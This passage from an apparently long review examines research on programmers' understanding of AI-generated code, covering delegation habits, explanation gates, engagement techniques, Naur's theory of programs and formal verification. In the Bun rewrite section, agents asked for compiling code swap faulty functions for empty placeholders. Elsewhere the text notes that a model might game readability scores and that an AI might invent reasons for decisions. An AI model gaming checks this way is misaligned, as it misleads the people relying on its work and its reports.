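Pasting in the problem description and keeping most of the generated lines each went with slower searches, and doing both went with much slower ones than the two separate effects would suggest. So people who kept most of the generated lines but had put the problem in their own words searched faster than those who pasted the description in and kept what came back. People who rated themselves as more proficient with AI tools also took about 35% longer per error for each point on a five-point scale,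 so experience with the tools evidently did not teach people to keep track of the code.

This analysis avoids the problem of tiny groups because it doesn't sort people into groups. But the researchers had not planned it, and it fits several effects to a single method from each of 35 people. Copying the description is also a rather poor sign of disengagement, because a careful programmer may paste it in to make sure that the assistant has every requirement. The tasks may also have shaped people's habits. When the researchers tested the grade-calculator task, the assistant got it wrong in all ten attempts from the description alone, so participants who were given that task almost had to write more prompts or repair the code.

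Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings from their experiment with the Trio library and sorted the AI users into six patterns. The number of people in each pattern, as given in Anthropic's account, adds up to 24, although the AI group had 26 members.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
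| Had the AI debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts are the most informative group, partly because they are the largest. They ran into many errors and fixed them on their own. On average, they scored about the same as the developers who worked without AI (65%), and they took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. Their use of AI went with no visible loss or gain in learning.

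The 86% average is the only one clearly above that of the group without AI, and it comes from two people. Individual quiz scores in this experiment typically varied by about 21 percentage points, so an average of two has a standard error of roughly 15 points. According to Anthropic, these two worked almost exactly like the four who delegated everything and averaged 39%, except that they then asked questions about the code. Two curious people could easily have scored well whatever they did, so the difference between the two averages is a weak basis for advice.

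Retyping the assistant's code was no better than pasting it, which suggests that understanding comes from thinking about the code rather than typing it. If so, Qiao and colleagues' verification loops would help only when people work something out while checking.

### Where people look when an agent makes the edits

A coding agent can change both what people check and how often. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) had 11 students work for 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot Chat and 20 minutes with Cursor's agent. Each student worked once on their own project and once on a codebase they had never seen. The team, which includes Qiao, is also at Oregon State.

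They divided the sessions into cycles, each covering what a student looked at between one prompt and the next. On their own projects, students read code in 29% of cycles with the agent and 73% with the chat. These two figures come from different students, because nobody used both tools on their own project. On the unfamiliar codebase, the difference was smaller, at 34% with the agent and 62% with the chat.

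Comparing the same students across both tools is fairer. The five who used the agent on their own projects read code in 62% of cycles with the chat and 29% with the agent. For the other six, the figures were 73% and 34%. Both groups read code about half as often with the agent, and the difference between the tools was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

With the agent, students checked the running application instead, looking at it in 83% of cycles, compared with 47% when they used the chat. In the most common cycle, they went straight from the prompt to the application without looking at the agent's reply or the code. About a quarter of their chat prompts asked how the code worked, but almost none of their agent prompts did. Most agent prompts described how the application should behave.

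This would explain how agent users can know what their program does without knowing the code in it. In the browser-game experiment, agent users predicted the effect of a change as well as chatbot users did, yet could barely recognise their own code. But Schutz and colleagues did not measure comprehension and had no condition without AI. Part of the difference also comes from the tools. Students had to open a file to apply the chat's suggestions, and the label for reading code included moving between files, so some of that "reading" was probably students looking for the right place.

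The students also wore headsets that recorded the brain's electrical activity at the scalp (EEG). Schutz and colleagues estimated mental effort from the balance between two frequency bands, and found that effort was higher with the agent than with the chat on both kinds of project. They also compared activity on the two sides of the forehead, because some psychologists use the difference as a sign of whether people feel drawn towards what they are doing. With the agent, this measure stayed close to neutral, even on students' own projects.

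Agent users in the browser-game experiment said the opposite about effort. Both findings could be right, since describing a large change and then testing it may be demanding even if the session as a whole feels easy. However, the EEG results are too weak to settle the question. The headset was noisier than laboratory equipment, the highest effort readings came from only three students using the agent on their own projects, and Schutz and colleagues did not test the EEG data for significance. Their observations of what students looked at are more reliable.

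People's attention can also fade within a single task. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four professional engineers, with less than one to more than ten years of experience, use an agent called Cline to write a script that copies data between Excel files. All four engaged closely with the task at the start, and three read the agent's plan carefully. While the agent worked, two of them looked around the room. At the end, they checked the resulting Excel file but not the code.

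Afterwards, none of the four engineers could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first one did. The number of functions is trivia, but not knowing what the first function does is a real gap in a script that short. However, the study did not compare them with engineers who wrote the script themselves, and the researchers supplied the prompt, so none of the four had a personal reason to care about the result. The one engineer who noticed a mistake in the output went back and gave the agent clearer instructions. This suggests that people may re-engage when something visibly fails, which will happen less often as agents improve.

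### Does checking produce understanding?

Across these experiments, people who handed whole tasks to an AI assistant and judged the results without studying the code generally understood less. Stronger programmers may both check more and understand more, so this pattern doesn't show that checking more improves understanding.

Suppose ten strong programmers score 80% on a quiz and ten weaker ones score 50%, whatever they do with the AI's code. Eight of the strong programmers review every edit, but only two of the weaker ones do. The ten who review average 74%, and the other ten average 56%. Reviewing has no effect on anyone's score in this example, yet it appears to add 18 points, slightly more than the difference in the browser-game experiment.

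Balepur and colleagues adjusted for background scores, but this removes only part of the problem. Understanding may also lead to checking. A programmer who knows how the application saves its data has an idea of what could go wrong and which file to open, while someone who is lost may see no point in opening any.

People also choose their habits to suit the work. Eleven of the Rostock participants said they were more comfortable leaving a task to AI when it was less critical, less complex or easy to check. If people delegate what they don't need to understand, they are partly choosing not to understand that code well, and making them review it would take time they had decided to spend elsewhere.

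A better habit may not be enough to improve understanding. In the Munich trial, a tutor that gave only hints did not significantly improve learning. That trial assigned tools at random, which none of the comparisons between habits did. To find out whether verification loops improve understanding, researchers would have to give everyone the same assistant and ask a random half to inspect and explain each change before continuing. Both halves would need the same amount of time with the code.

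## Teaching methods and tool designs meant to preserve understanding

Researchers have tested only a few of the remedies they suggest. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) required a randomly chosen group of novices to explain AI-generated code before they could use it, which is close to assigning verification at random. Epistemic debt, also called cognitive debt, is the difference between the understanding a program requires and the understanding its developer has.

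### Explaining code before using it

The 78 participants were undergraduates and recent coding bootcamp graduates. They knew basic JavaScript but had never worked professionally with React, the library they had to use. A third worked without AI, a third used an AI model freely in the Cursor editor, and a third used the same model behind an "Explanation Gate".

When participants in the gated group tried to apply generated code, a window blocked the editor and prompted them to explain the code's causal logic and how it handled state updates (changes to the data the application currently holds). A second AI model scored the explanation from 1 to 5, and passing required a score of 3, which meant explaining why the code worked as well as what it did. Participants who scored lower received two or three guiding questions and tried again. On average, participants encountered the gate 6.6 times and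 needed 2.4 attempts each time.

All participants had up to 90 minutes to build an application for choosing courses. Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and broke each program by removing the `await` commands that made it wait for the database to confirm a choice, and the code that undid a failed enrolment. A newly chosen course still appeared, but vanished when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the fault.

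| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the application | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Fixed the fault unaided | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The gate added 16 minutes, about a third more time, without significantly reducing the amount of completed work. Gated users fixed the fault more often than unrestricted users, by 38 percentage points (p ≈ 0.01, calculated from the counts). The 95% interval runs from about 14 to 63 points, so the benefit could be modest or very large.

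However, the gate had drawn participants' attention to the part of the code that later broke. It prompted them about state updates, and one of the sample explanations used to calibrate the scoring was that `await` makes the application wait for the database before it updates the list of courses. Participants who had written something similar knew where to look when courses started vanishing. A fault in an unrelated part, such as the code that detects clashing timetables, would show whether they understood the rest of the program any better.

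Gated users also spent longer with the code, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the interruption itself may have helped. A study could test this by giving another group the same delay, with the code on the screen but no explanation to write.

The comparison with people who worked without AI is less clear, because many of them had finished less of the application and so had less code to search. The paper does not explain how Sankaranarayanan planted the fault if someone had not yet got enrolment working. It also reports that both AI groups met 100% of the requirements, which doesn't fit their average scores of 92% and 89%.

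Sankaranarayanan calculates epistemic debt by subtracting the percentage of people who fixed the fault from the average application score. This gives 69 points for unrestricted users and 28 for gated users. The repair rates are more informative than this difference, which combines two percentages that measure different things. A harder fault would increase everyone's "debt" even if nobody understood their code any less.

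### Seven ways to make learners engage

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares seven techniques that make learners do something with generated code before they can use it.

| Technique | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| Guided-Write-Over | Types over every generated line while reading explanations |
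| Solve-Code-Puzzle | Puts scrambled lines into the right order |
| Verify-and-Review | Finds and fixes three or four errors that the AI has planted |
| Interactive-Pseudo-Code | Writes the code from an outline in ordinary language |
| Explain-before-Usage | Answers questions about highlighted parts of the code |
| Lead-and-Reveal | Works out what the next step should do, then sees the line that does it |
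| Trace-and-Predict | Steps through the running code and predicts the values of variables |

In the first trial, 82 students from a data structures course either used one of the techniques or received the code with an ordinary explanation. After four tasks, they wrote two similar programs without AI. Students who had used Lead-and-Reveal averaged 58, compared with 32 for those given ordinary explanations. But each group had only 10 or 11 students, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

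The second trial tested revised versions of two techniques. Each of the 42 students used both techniques and the ordinary explanations, on different topics, and then filled in missing lines in similar programs without AI.

| Average | Ordinary explanation | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 58 | 55 | 64 |
| Time with the technique | 8 min | 14 min | 21 min |

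The differences in scores were again not significant (p = 0.15), and Lead-and-Reveal, the best technique in the first trial, now had the lowest average. Students used each technique for only one main task, so longer practice might still help, but so far the techniques have added time without a clear gain in learning.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues nevertheless call Lead-and-Reveal the most effective technique, partly because students who used it judged their own ability better. The correlation between their confidence and their later scores was 0.26 (p = 0.017), compared with 0.16 for ordinary explanations and 0.15 for Trace-and-Predict. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The p-value also fits 84 observations rather than 42, so they seem to have counted each student's two test tasks separately. With one observation per student, a correlation of 0.26 would have a p-value of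 about 0.10.

Explain-before-Usage resembles the Explanation Gate but showed no significant benefit. One difference is that Explain-before-Usage gave students the correct answer after three attempts, whereas the gate stayed closed. The trials also differed in what they measured. Kazemitabaar and colleagues measured learning by testing whether students could write new code, while Sankaranarayanan tested whether participants could repair the program they had just built.

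There is some evidence that puzzles can help students learn. When students ask for help, the tool CodeTailor gives them scrambled code to put in order. Kazemitabaar and colleagues cite an evaluation by Hou and colleagues in which students learned more from these puzzles than from receiving the corrected code.

### A diagram of what the agent built

Other tools try to make a program easier to follow without asking people questions. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) added a diagram to a coding agent's chat window. A language model reads the project and divides it into at most eight modules according to what the software does, regardless of how the files are organised. Labelled arrows show how the modules work together. A module blinks while the agent reads or edits its files, and stays highlighted if the agent has changed it. The developer can click on a module for more detail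 or to request a change there.

Sixteen developers used the same tool, half with the diagram and half without it. They had 15 minutes for each of three changes to a library that turns plain text into web pages, and everyone passed all the tests. They then answered questions about the features they had asked the agent to build. Median scores were low in both groups, at 6.0 out of 16 with the diagram and 5.5 without. With only eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a large difference.

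Both groups earned 44 points in total, but in different ways. The group with the diagram earned 37 for explaining relationships between parts of the program and 7 for giving exact locations in the code, while the group without it earned 27 and 17. Chou and colleagues argue that relationships are more valuable to know, because a quick search can recover a forgotten location. However, participants could still look at the tool during the test, so some may have read the relationships off the diagram. That makes the diagram a useful reference, but the result doesn't show that people built a better mental model. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

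People who used the diagram took about half a minute longer on the first change but two to four minutes less on each of the others, so it did not clearly slow them down. Those without it slowed down more as the project grew, but Chou and colleagues had not planned this comparison and treat the result as something to test again.

People in both groups pasted the task description straight into the agent. Chou and colleagues point out that neither version can do much to support understanding if the task doesn't require any. They would first change the experiment to use tasks that people can't delegate in one message.

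*Rasoi* (2026) describes a similar idea, visual diffs, which show how an agent has changed a program's structure. Twelve regular users of coding agents tried them in their own work for a week and reported on their experiences. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether visual diffs improved understanding.

### Designs without a trial

Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agents That Teach* that developers used to learn while searching for a fix and weighing alternatives. Someone who pastes an error into an agent gets the fix without this learning. The researchers report only "promising feedback" from demonstrations inside their company, Accenture, and no user study.

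Their prototype, SHIELD, is meant to restore some of that learning without interrupting the developer. Suppose an agent changes a payment program so that it waits longer after each failed attempt to send a message. SHIELD has the agent record what it changed, why, and which alternatives it considered. It then checks whether the developer has shown familiarity with the idea. If not, it adds a question to a list that the developer can open at any time. A weak answer leads to a short lesson and a follow-up question.

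SHIELD assumes that developers understand the concepts in code they wrote themselves. This assumption is risky for beginners, who can't always explain their own working programs, as the online course from autumn 2020 showed.

Qiao and colleagues suggest several features for coding assistants as design hypotheses. Some participants found Copilot's explanations too narrow, so a proposed "comprehension mode" would explain why a change is needed and which other parts of the code it might affect. To discourage people from pasting in whole solutions, an assistant could first ask which files the programmer expects to change, then reveal the code one piece at a time and point out where it differs from the prediction.

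These last two ideas closely resemble Lead-and-Reveal, which almost doubled the time taken in its second trial without improving scores. The results don't rule out a benefit for professionals working on a large codebase, but they are a reason to test the features before building them into everyday tools.

Balepur and colleagues propose that an agent should detect when someone has copied the requirements into a prompt, then nudge them to review their code and rewrite the request in technical terms. They base this on their finding that students who used code terms scored higher on the quiz. But 79% of the agent prompts in their experiment copied the requirements, so such an agent would have interrupted students often.

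Balepur and colleagues also suggest training agents to write more readable code, because agent users whose JavaScript files were shorter and had fewer comments tended to understand them better, though this may only be because they had less to remember. Removing comments could also make code harder to work with, since several students said that comments helped them extend their games. A trial could compare how well students understand the same program written in two styles. Balepur and colleagues also warn that a model trained on readability scores might learn to raise the scores without making its code easier to read.

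### Assessing more than a working program

A student can pass every test of `podium` without knowing why line 2 copies the list, so teachers also need ways to check understanding directly.

One option Qiao and colleagues suggest is an annotated diff, in which students mark each generated change and explain its purpose and how it interacts with the existing code. This can reveal when a student knows what a line does but not why the program needs it. For example, a student might write that line 2 "turns the scores into a list", which is true but doesn't explain the line's purpose. However, an assistant can write the annotations too.

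In an oral code defence, the instructor picks a function and asks about its side effects, or how the student would handle a new requirement. The next question can depend on the answer, so a memorised explanation won't help a student much. This is probably the hardest method to fake, but examining 200 students for ten minutes each would take more than 33 hours.

Questions generated from a student's own program take less work, and they can cover what would happen if a line were removed. In the browser-game experiment, they revealed a loss of understanding that the marks for the games did not. Students would have to answer under supervision, though, because otherwise they could ask an AI assistant. Teachers should also prefer questions about the code's purpose and behaviour to recall questions.

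Some teachers may want to collect students' prompts as well. Qiao and colleagues advise caution, because a student can write a long, detailed prompt and still leave all the reasoning to the AI. They give more weight to evidence that the student inspected, revised and tested the code.

Qiao and colleagues also expect assessment to change how students work. If marks depend only on whether the program works, students have little reason to keep reading the code once the tests pass. This is plausible, but Qiao and colleagues did not test it.

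### Would people leave it switched on?

Many of these remedies make the tool slower, and people tend to prefer faster tools. In the browser-game experiment, for example, students preferred the agent, and in Munich, ChatGPT was easier to use than the hint-giving tutor.

Sankaranarayanan reports that 72% of gated users initially called the gate annoying or an obstacle. Some came to value it, and 64% of those who fixed the fault said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. Users could not turn the gate off. The software stopped them from saving unexplained code, and it reversed edits that bypassed the gate. The trial therefore measured the effect of a compulsory gate, and an optional one might have a much smaller effect.

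In the second trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 15 of the 42 students were reluctant to use Trace-and-Predict, mainly because it took too long. A student in the first trial complained that it had no skip button. The researchers also cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on tools that made people think before accepting an AI's advice. People using these tools were less likely to rely on the advice when they shouldn't, but they rated the tools less favourably.

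Lead-and-Reveal took students almost twice as long as ordinary explanations, but they rated its workload about the same (60 versus 59 out of 100). They rated Trace-and-Predict higher, at 67. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that people tolerate effort better when it helps them solve the problem than when it feels repetitive.

Optional tools avoid the annoyance but are easy to ignore. In Chou and colleagues' trial, the diagram marked changed modules 19 times, but participants looked into one of them before their next request only nine of those times. All eight diagram users admitted accepting at least some changes without properly checking them. They had used the tool for about an hour, and anyone who finished early was supposed to spend the remaining time inspecting the code. People with a deadline would probably look less often.

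Some programmers choose to put in extra effort. When Oertel and colleagues interviewed participants about their weaker understanding of generated code, some had changed how they used AI, some avoided it altogether, and some accepted the loss. A teacher can make an explanation gate compulsory in the course's own software but can't stop students from opening another assistant at home. To find out whether people would keep using a gate outside a laboratory, researchers could add a skip button and record how often people press it over several weeks.

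## Does the programmer still need to understand the code?

An explanation gate that adds 16 minutes to a task is only worthwhile if somebody will need the understanding it produces. If an AI system can explain, repair or replace the code on request, a programmer might reasonably skip the reading and start on the next feature. The argument that this does harm has four premises:

1. The code will need changing or repair.
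2. A person will sometimes have to do that work, or judge whether an AI has done it properly.
3. Doing or judging the work requires an understanding of the code.
4. Understanding costs more to recover later than to build at the time.

All four have to hold. Someone who rejects even one can accept every experimental result on the comprehension-performance gap and still see no problem.

### Naur's "theory" of a program

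Long before AI assistants, Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up, and that the program's text is secondary. Naur called this knowledge a theory, borrowing the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

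According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to fit in a change. For `podium`, that would include knowing what a zero means to the people reading the results, why line 2 copies the list, and where a rule about tied scores should go.

Naur's main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Group A had written one, and group B wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger programming language. Group B received the annotated code, full documentation and personal advice. But in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored the compiler's existing features, although the documentation discussed them at length. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the compiler's design. Other programmers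 later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it. The death becomes visible when nobody can respond intelligently to a request to change the program. Naur thought it "strictly impossible" for a new team to rebuild the theory from documentation alone.

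The compiler story is a good illustration but weak evidence, because it is a single case, from the experience of Naur or someone Naur knew, and many things could have gone wrong in ten years. Naur also argued that only people can see which existing facility a new request resembles, because nobody can write down rules for it. This argument is less convincing now that language models can recognise similarities without anyone writing the rules. An AI system given group A's documentation might well have found the unused facilities.

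### Whose debt is it?

Recent authors describe a lack of understanding as a debt, but they disagree about whose debt it is. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) treats cognitive debt as a property of a team. Individual developers may feel confused or lose confidence, but the debt consists of gaps in the team's shared understanding. Storey distinguishes it from technical debt, which is in the code, and from intent debt, which is a lack of written goals and reasons.

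*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines the debt as something either an individual or a team can have. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) assigns it to the team, while Oertel and colleagues define a purely individual version for their experiment.

| | Term | Whose understanding | What it falls short of |
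|---|---|---|---|
| Storey | Cognitive debt | A team's | What the team needs to change the system safely |
| Tavantzis and colleagues | Cognitive debt | A person's or a team's | What current or future work requires |
| Ahmad | Comprehension debt | A team's | What maintaining and modifying the code requires |
| Oertel and colleagues | Individual cognitive debt | One person's | What a specific task requires |

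The names don't settle the question either. Storey associates "comprehension debt" with what individual developers understand, whereas Ahmad uses it for teams.

Ahmad's evidence doesn't quite match the definition. It comes from 621 diary entries by 207 students in Sweden, who worked in teams of four to six on an eight-week software project. Ahmad found four things that add to the debt: accepting code without understanding it, using code from an AI that didn't know the project, losing the habit of working things out, and failing to notice the AI's mistakes. Some students reduced the debt by having the AI explain code or by rewriting its code until they understood it.

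But diaries describe what individuals did and felt. If a student pastes in a screen layout without understanding it, a teammate may still be able to explain it. In one entry, a student got a long, useless answer from ChatGPT and then solved the problem with the team's help. To measure a team's debt, researchers would have to find out which parts of the program nobody on the team could explain.

The experiments on the comprehension-performance gap tested people one at a time, so they did not measure how well a team understands its code. If four developers each understand a different quarter of an application, the team understands all of it, as long as they know whom to ask and nobody leaves. Tavantzis and colleagues accept that gaps in one person's understanding do no harm if the team can cover them.

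AI makes it less likely, though, that someone on the team understands the code. A team could usually count on whoever wrote a piece of code to understand it at least partly. If that person generated it and didn't read it closely, perhaps nobody does. A colleague could come to understand the code by reviewing it, but some of the practitioners whose writing Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed say there is now too much generated code to review in depth.

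### Software that nobody will change

Some code will never need repair. Somebody who needs to merge two spreadsheets once can generate a script, check the merged file and delete the script, without needing to understand how it worked. Practitioners in the same review similarly think that programmers can get by with a shallower understanding of prototypes than of software that a team will maintain for years.

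It is hard to know in advance which code is disposable. Storey describes student teams in an entrepreneurship course who reasonably worried little about code quality because they wanted quick feedback on their product ideas. By week eight, one team was stuck because simple changes were breaking unexpected parts of the product. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

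This is one teacher's account of one team, and messy code may have caused some of the trouble. But it shows how a quick experiment can turn into a product that people need to change. At that point, throwing the code away and starting again is sensible if the code is still small.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

AI agents can now do maintenance that teams of people would have considered impractical. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude, supervised by Sumner, did it in 11 days.

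This is Sumner's own account, and Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Sumner adds that Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent, has run on the new version since June 2026 and that "barely anyone noticed". Sumner put the cost of the rewrite at about $165,000 at list prices.

The rewrite added more than a million lines, far too many for Sumner to review one by one. Sumner relied instead on an existing test suite with a million checks, and on separate copies of Claude that looked for faults in each change. So a team can safely use code without a person understanding every line.

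But Sumner did understand Bun, having written its first version alone in a year. Before the agents started, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns in the old code into Rust, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, the agents began replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed and changed their instructions. The tests would probably have exposed the placeholders eventually, but only because the tests already existed.

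The task also suited this approach because the old program defined what the new one should do. Most maintenance changes what a program does, and existing tests can't show whether the new behaviour is right. Sumner had the agents keep the new code close to the original so that the team could still maintain it. In Naur's terms, the program stayed alive, because the people who had its theory were still in charge and could recognise its structure.

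Many people who supervise an agent know much less about the program. Ahmad points out that students often turn to AI because they lack knowledge of the subject, which also stops them noticing its mistakes. Telling them to verify the output doesn't help much if they don't know what a mistake would look like. Tavantzis and colleagues suggest that developers who no longer understand their system may rely on AI for decisions they can't evaluate, and then understand even less. They say that nobody has tested this yet.

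### Proof instead of reading

Tests check only the inputs somebody chose. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. A small program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The AI's mistakes in writing the proof don't matter, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI can try again.

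A proof can replace some reading of the code. If it shows that a program never makes a memory error, nobody has to search for one. But a program without memory errors can still give the wrong answer.

Suppose an AI proves that `podium` always returns the three best scores in order, with zeros where scores are missing. The proof would still be valid if someone deleted line 2, but the function would then alter its caller's list. To catch this fault, somebody has to specify that `podium` must leave its input unchanged.

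A good AI would probably suggest adding that. Other questions depend on what people want. If two athletes tie for the best score, should the list include both scores or show three different ones? A person has to decide this because it can't be determined from the code or the proof. They can do so without reading any Python, as long as they understand the competition. This partly supports people who think programmers can stop reading code. Even with formal verification, people still need understanding, but much of what they need to understand is the problem rather than the lines of code.

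Programmers who rely on a proof also have to trust things it does not check. The Ethereum Foundation lists several of these for one verification project, including the specification, the tools that translate the code into the proof system, and the exact wording of the theorems. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that automated tests found a memory error in a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The error was outside the proof, in the software that runs programs written in the proof language Lean.

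*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* notes that many, if not most, changes to ordinary software also change its formal specification. People can settle the specification of a compression library once and reuse it, because the library should do the same thing next year as today. But each time an online shop changes its discounts, somebody has to judge a new specification.

### Code that other people understand

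Programmers have always used code they haven't read. `podium` calls Python's built-in `max`, and hardly anyone who uses `max` knows how it works. Storey accepts that developers have long relied on libraries they didn't fully understand and copied answers from the website Stack Overflow without understanding them. On this view, programmers can use AI-generated code in the same way.

The comparison with `max` fails because Python has maintainers who understand the function and can repair it. Millions of people also use it, so somebody would probably have noticed a serious fault by now. A function that an assistant wrote this morning has one user and no maintainer except the person who asked for it. Code copied from Stack Overflow is a closer match, since it often has no maintainer either, but copying it created the same debt on a smaller scale. Storey worries that the debt now builds up faster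 and is harder to detect.

A team can also make code familiar before anyone writes it, by setting conventions for it. Two of the developers Latif and colleagues watched relied on their team's conventions to navigate code they had barely typed. The conventions were in a shared instruction file that the agent loads automatically. The researchers call this convention-based comprehension and argue that research on cognitive debt has overlooked it.

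Conventions can explain why code is written a certain way, as well as where to find it. If a team has a rule that functions never alter the lists they receive, anyone who knows the rule can see why line 2 of `podium` is there. But a convention can't explain a one-off decision, such as filling missing places with zeros. Conventions also help only if the agent follows them. Latif and colleagues therefore suggest that tools should mark the parts of a change that depart from convention, so that people know where to read closely.

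The evidence is thin. It comes from two developers, and finding a file quickly doesn't show that someone could change it safely. Many instruction files are also poor. Latif and colleagues cite an analysis of 238 of them in which more than 99% had at least one known weakness.

### The price of finding out later

Even if somebody will eventually need to understand the code, they could wait until then and ask an AI to explain it. Oertel and colleagues warn that generating code may only postpone the work, and that programmers could later lose more time than they saved. That did not happen in their experiment, but participants were searching short methods they had just finished.

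An AI can usually explain what code does, because it can read the code. The reasons for a decision are harder to recover if nobody wrote them down. One article reviewed by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that an AI may invent a confident-sounding reason. Another compares the end of an AI session to a senior engineer's departure from a company. The engineer leaves notes and messages and may still answer a phone call, but the AI's context disappears when the session ends. A team can prevent part of this loss by having the AI record the reasons for its choices as it works.

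Another option is to rewrite the code, and here Naur's argument partly supports the optimists. Naur advised a new team to discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh, because building a theory to fit somebody else's code is slow and frustrating. Starting again takes much less work with AI, and Storey suggests having an agent reimplement a feature to repair cognitive debt. But Naur's new team would gain its theory by solving the problem itself. If an agent solves it, the team may understand the new code no better than the old, so the rewrite helps only if people take part in the design.

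Whether to learn the code now depends partly on how likely somebody is to need the knowledge. Suppose it takes two hours to understand a component today and four hours to work it out during a later repair. Learning it now is worthwhile only if the chance of needing that repair is above 50%. If the delay would also cause damage equivalent to 40 hours of work, the threshold drops to about 5%.

Better AI explanations make code easier to repair later, so a developer has less reason to study it now. Developers also forget some of what they learn before the code needs repair, which reduces the benefit of studying it early.

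Nobody has measured these harms well in real projects. One practitioner in the review contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does, but that is a single account. Most of the 76 sources are articles by practitioners, and people who write about cognitive debt probably think it is a problem. Many were also responding to the same blog post by Storey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

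### Where the reading still pays

The objections succeed for some uses and fail for others.

| Use | What can replace reading the code | What somebody still has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| A script for a single job | Checking the output | What a correct result looks like |
| Moving a program to another language | The old program and its tests | The program's structure, if people will maintain it |
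| A library with a stable purpose | Proofs of stated properties | Whether those are the right properties |
| A routine feature in a familiar codebase | Team conventions and tests | Any part that departs from the conventions |
| Payments, logins or deleting data | Tests and proofs, for particular rules | How it could fail, and why it works the way it does |

The last row comes from a practitioner's list of areas that need especially strong human ownership. The list also includes moving data from one database structure to another. Mistakes in these areas can be expensive or impossible to undo, so a team can't always wait for a fault to appear before learning how the code works.

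The amount of AI-generated code is a poor guide to the risk. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that someone can delegate heavily and incur little debt if they check, explain and maintain the result, while a single critical component that nobody understands can create a lot. A team with 50,000 generated lines of report layouts may be safer than one with 200 generated lines for choosing which customer records to delete.
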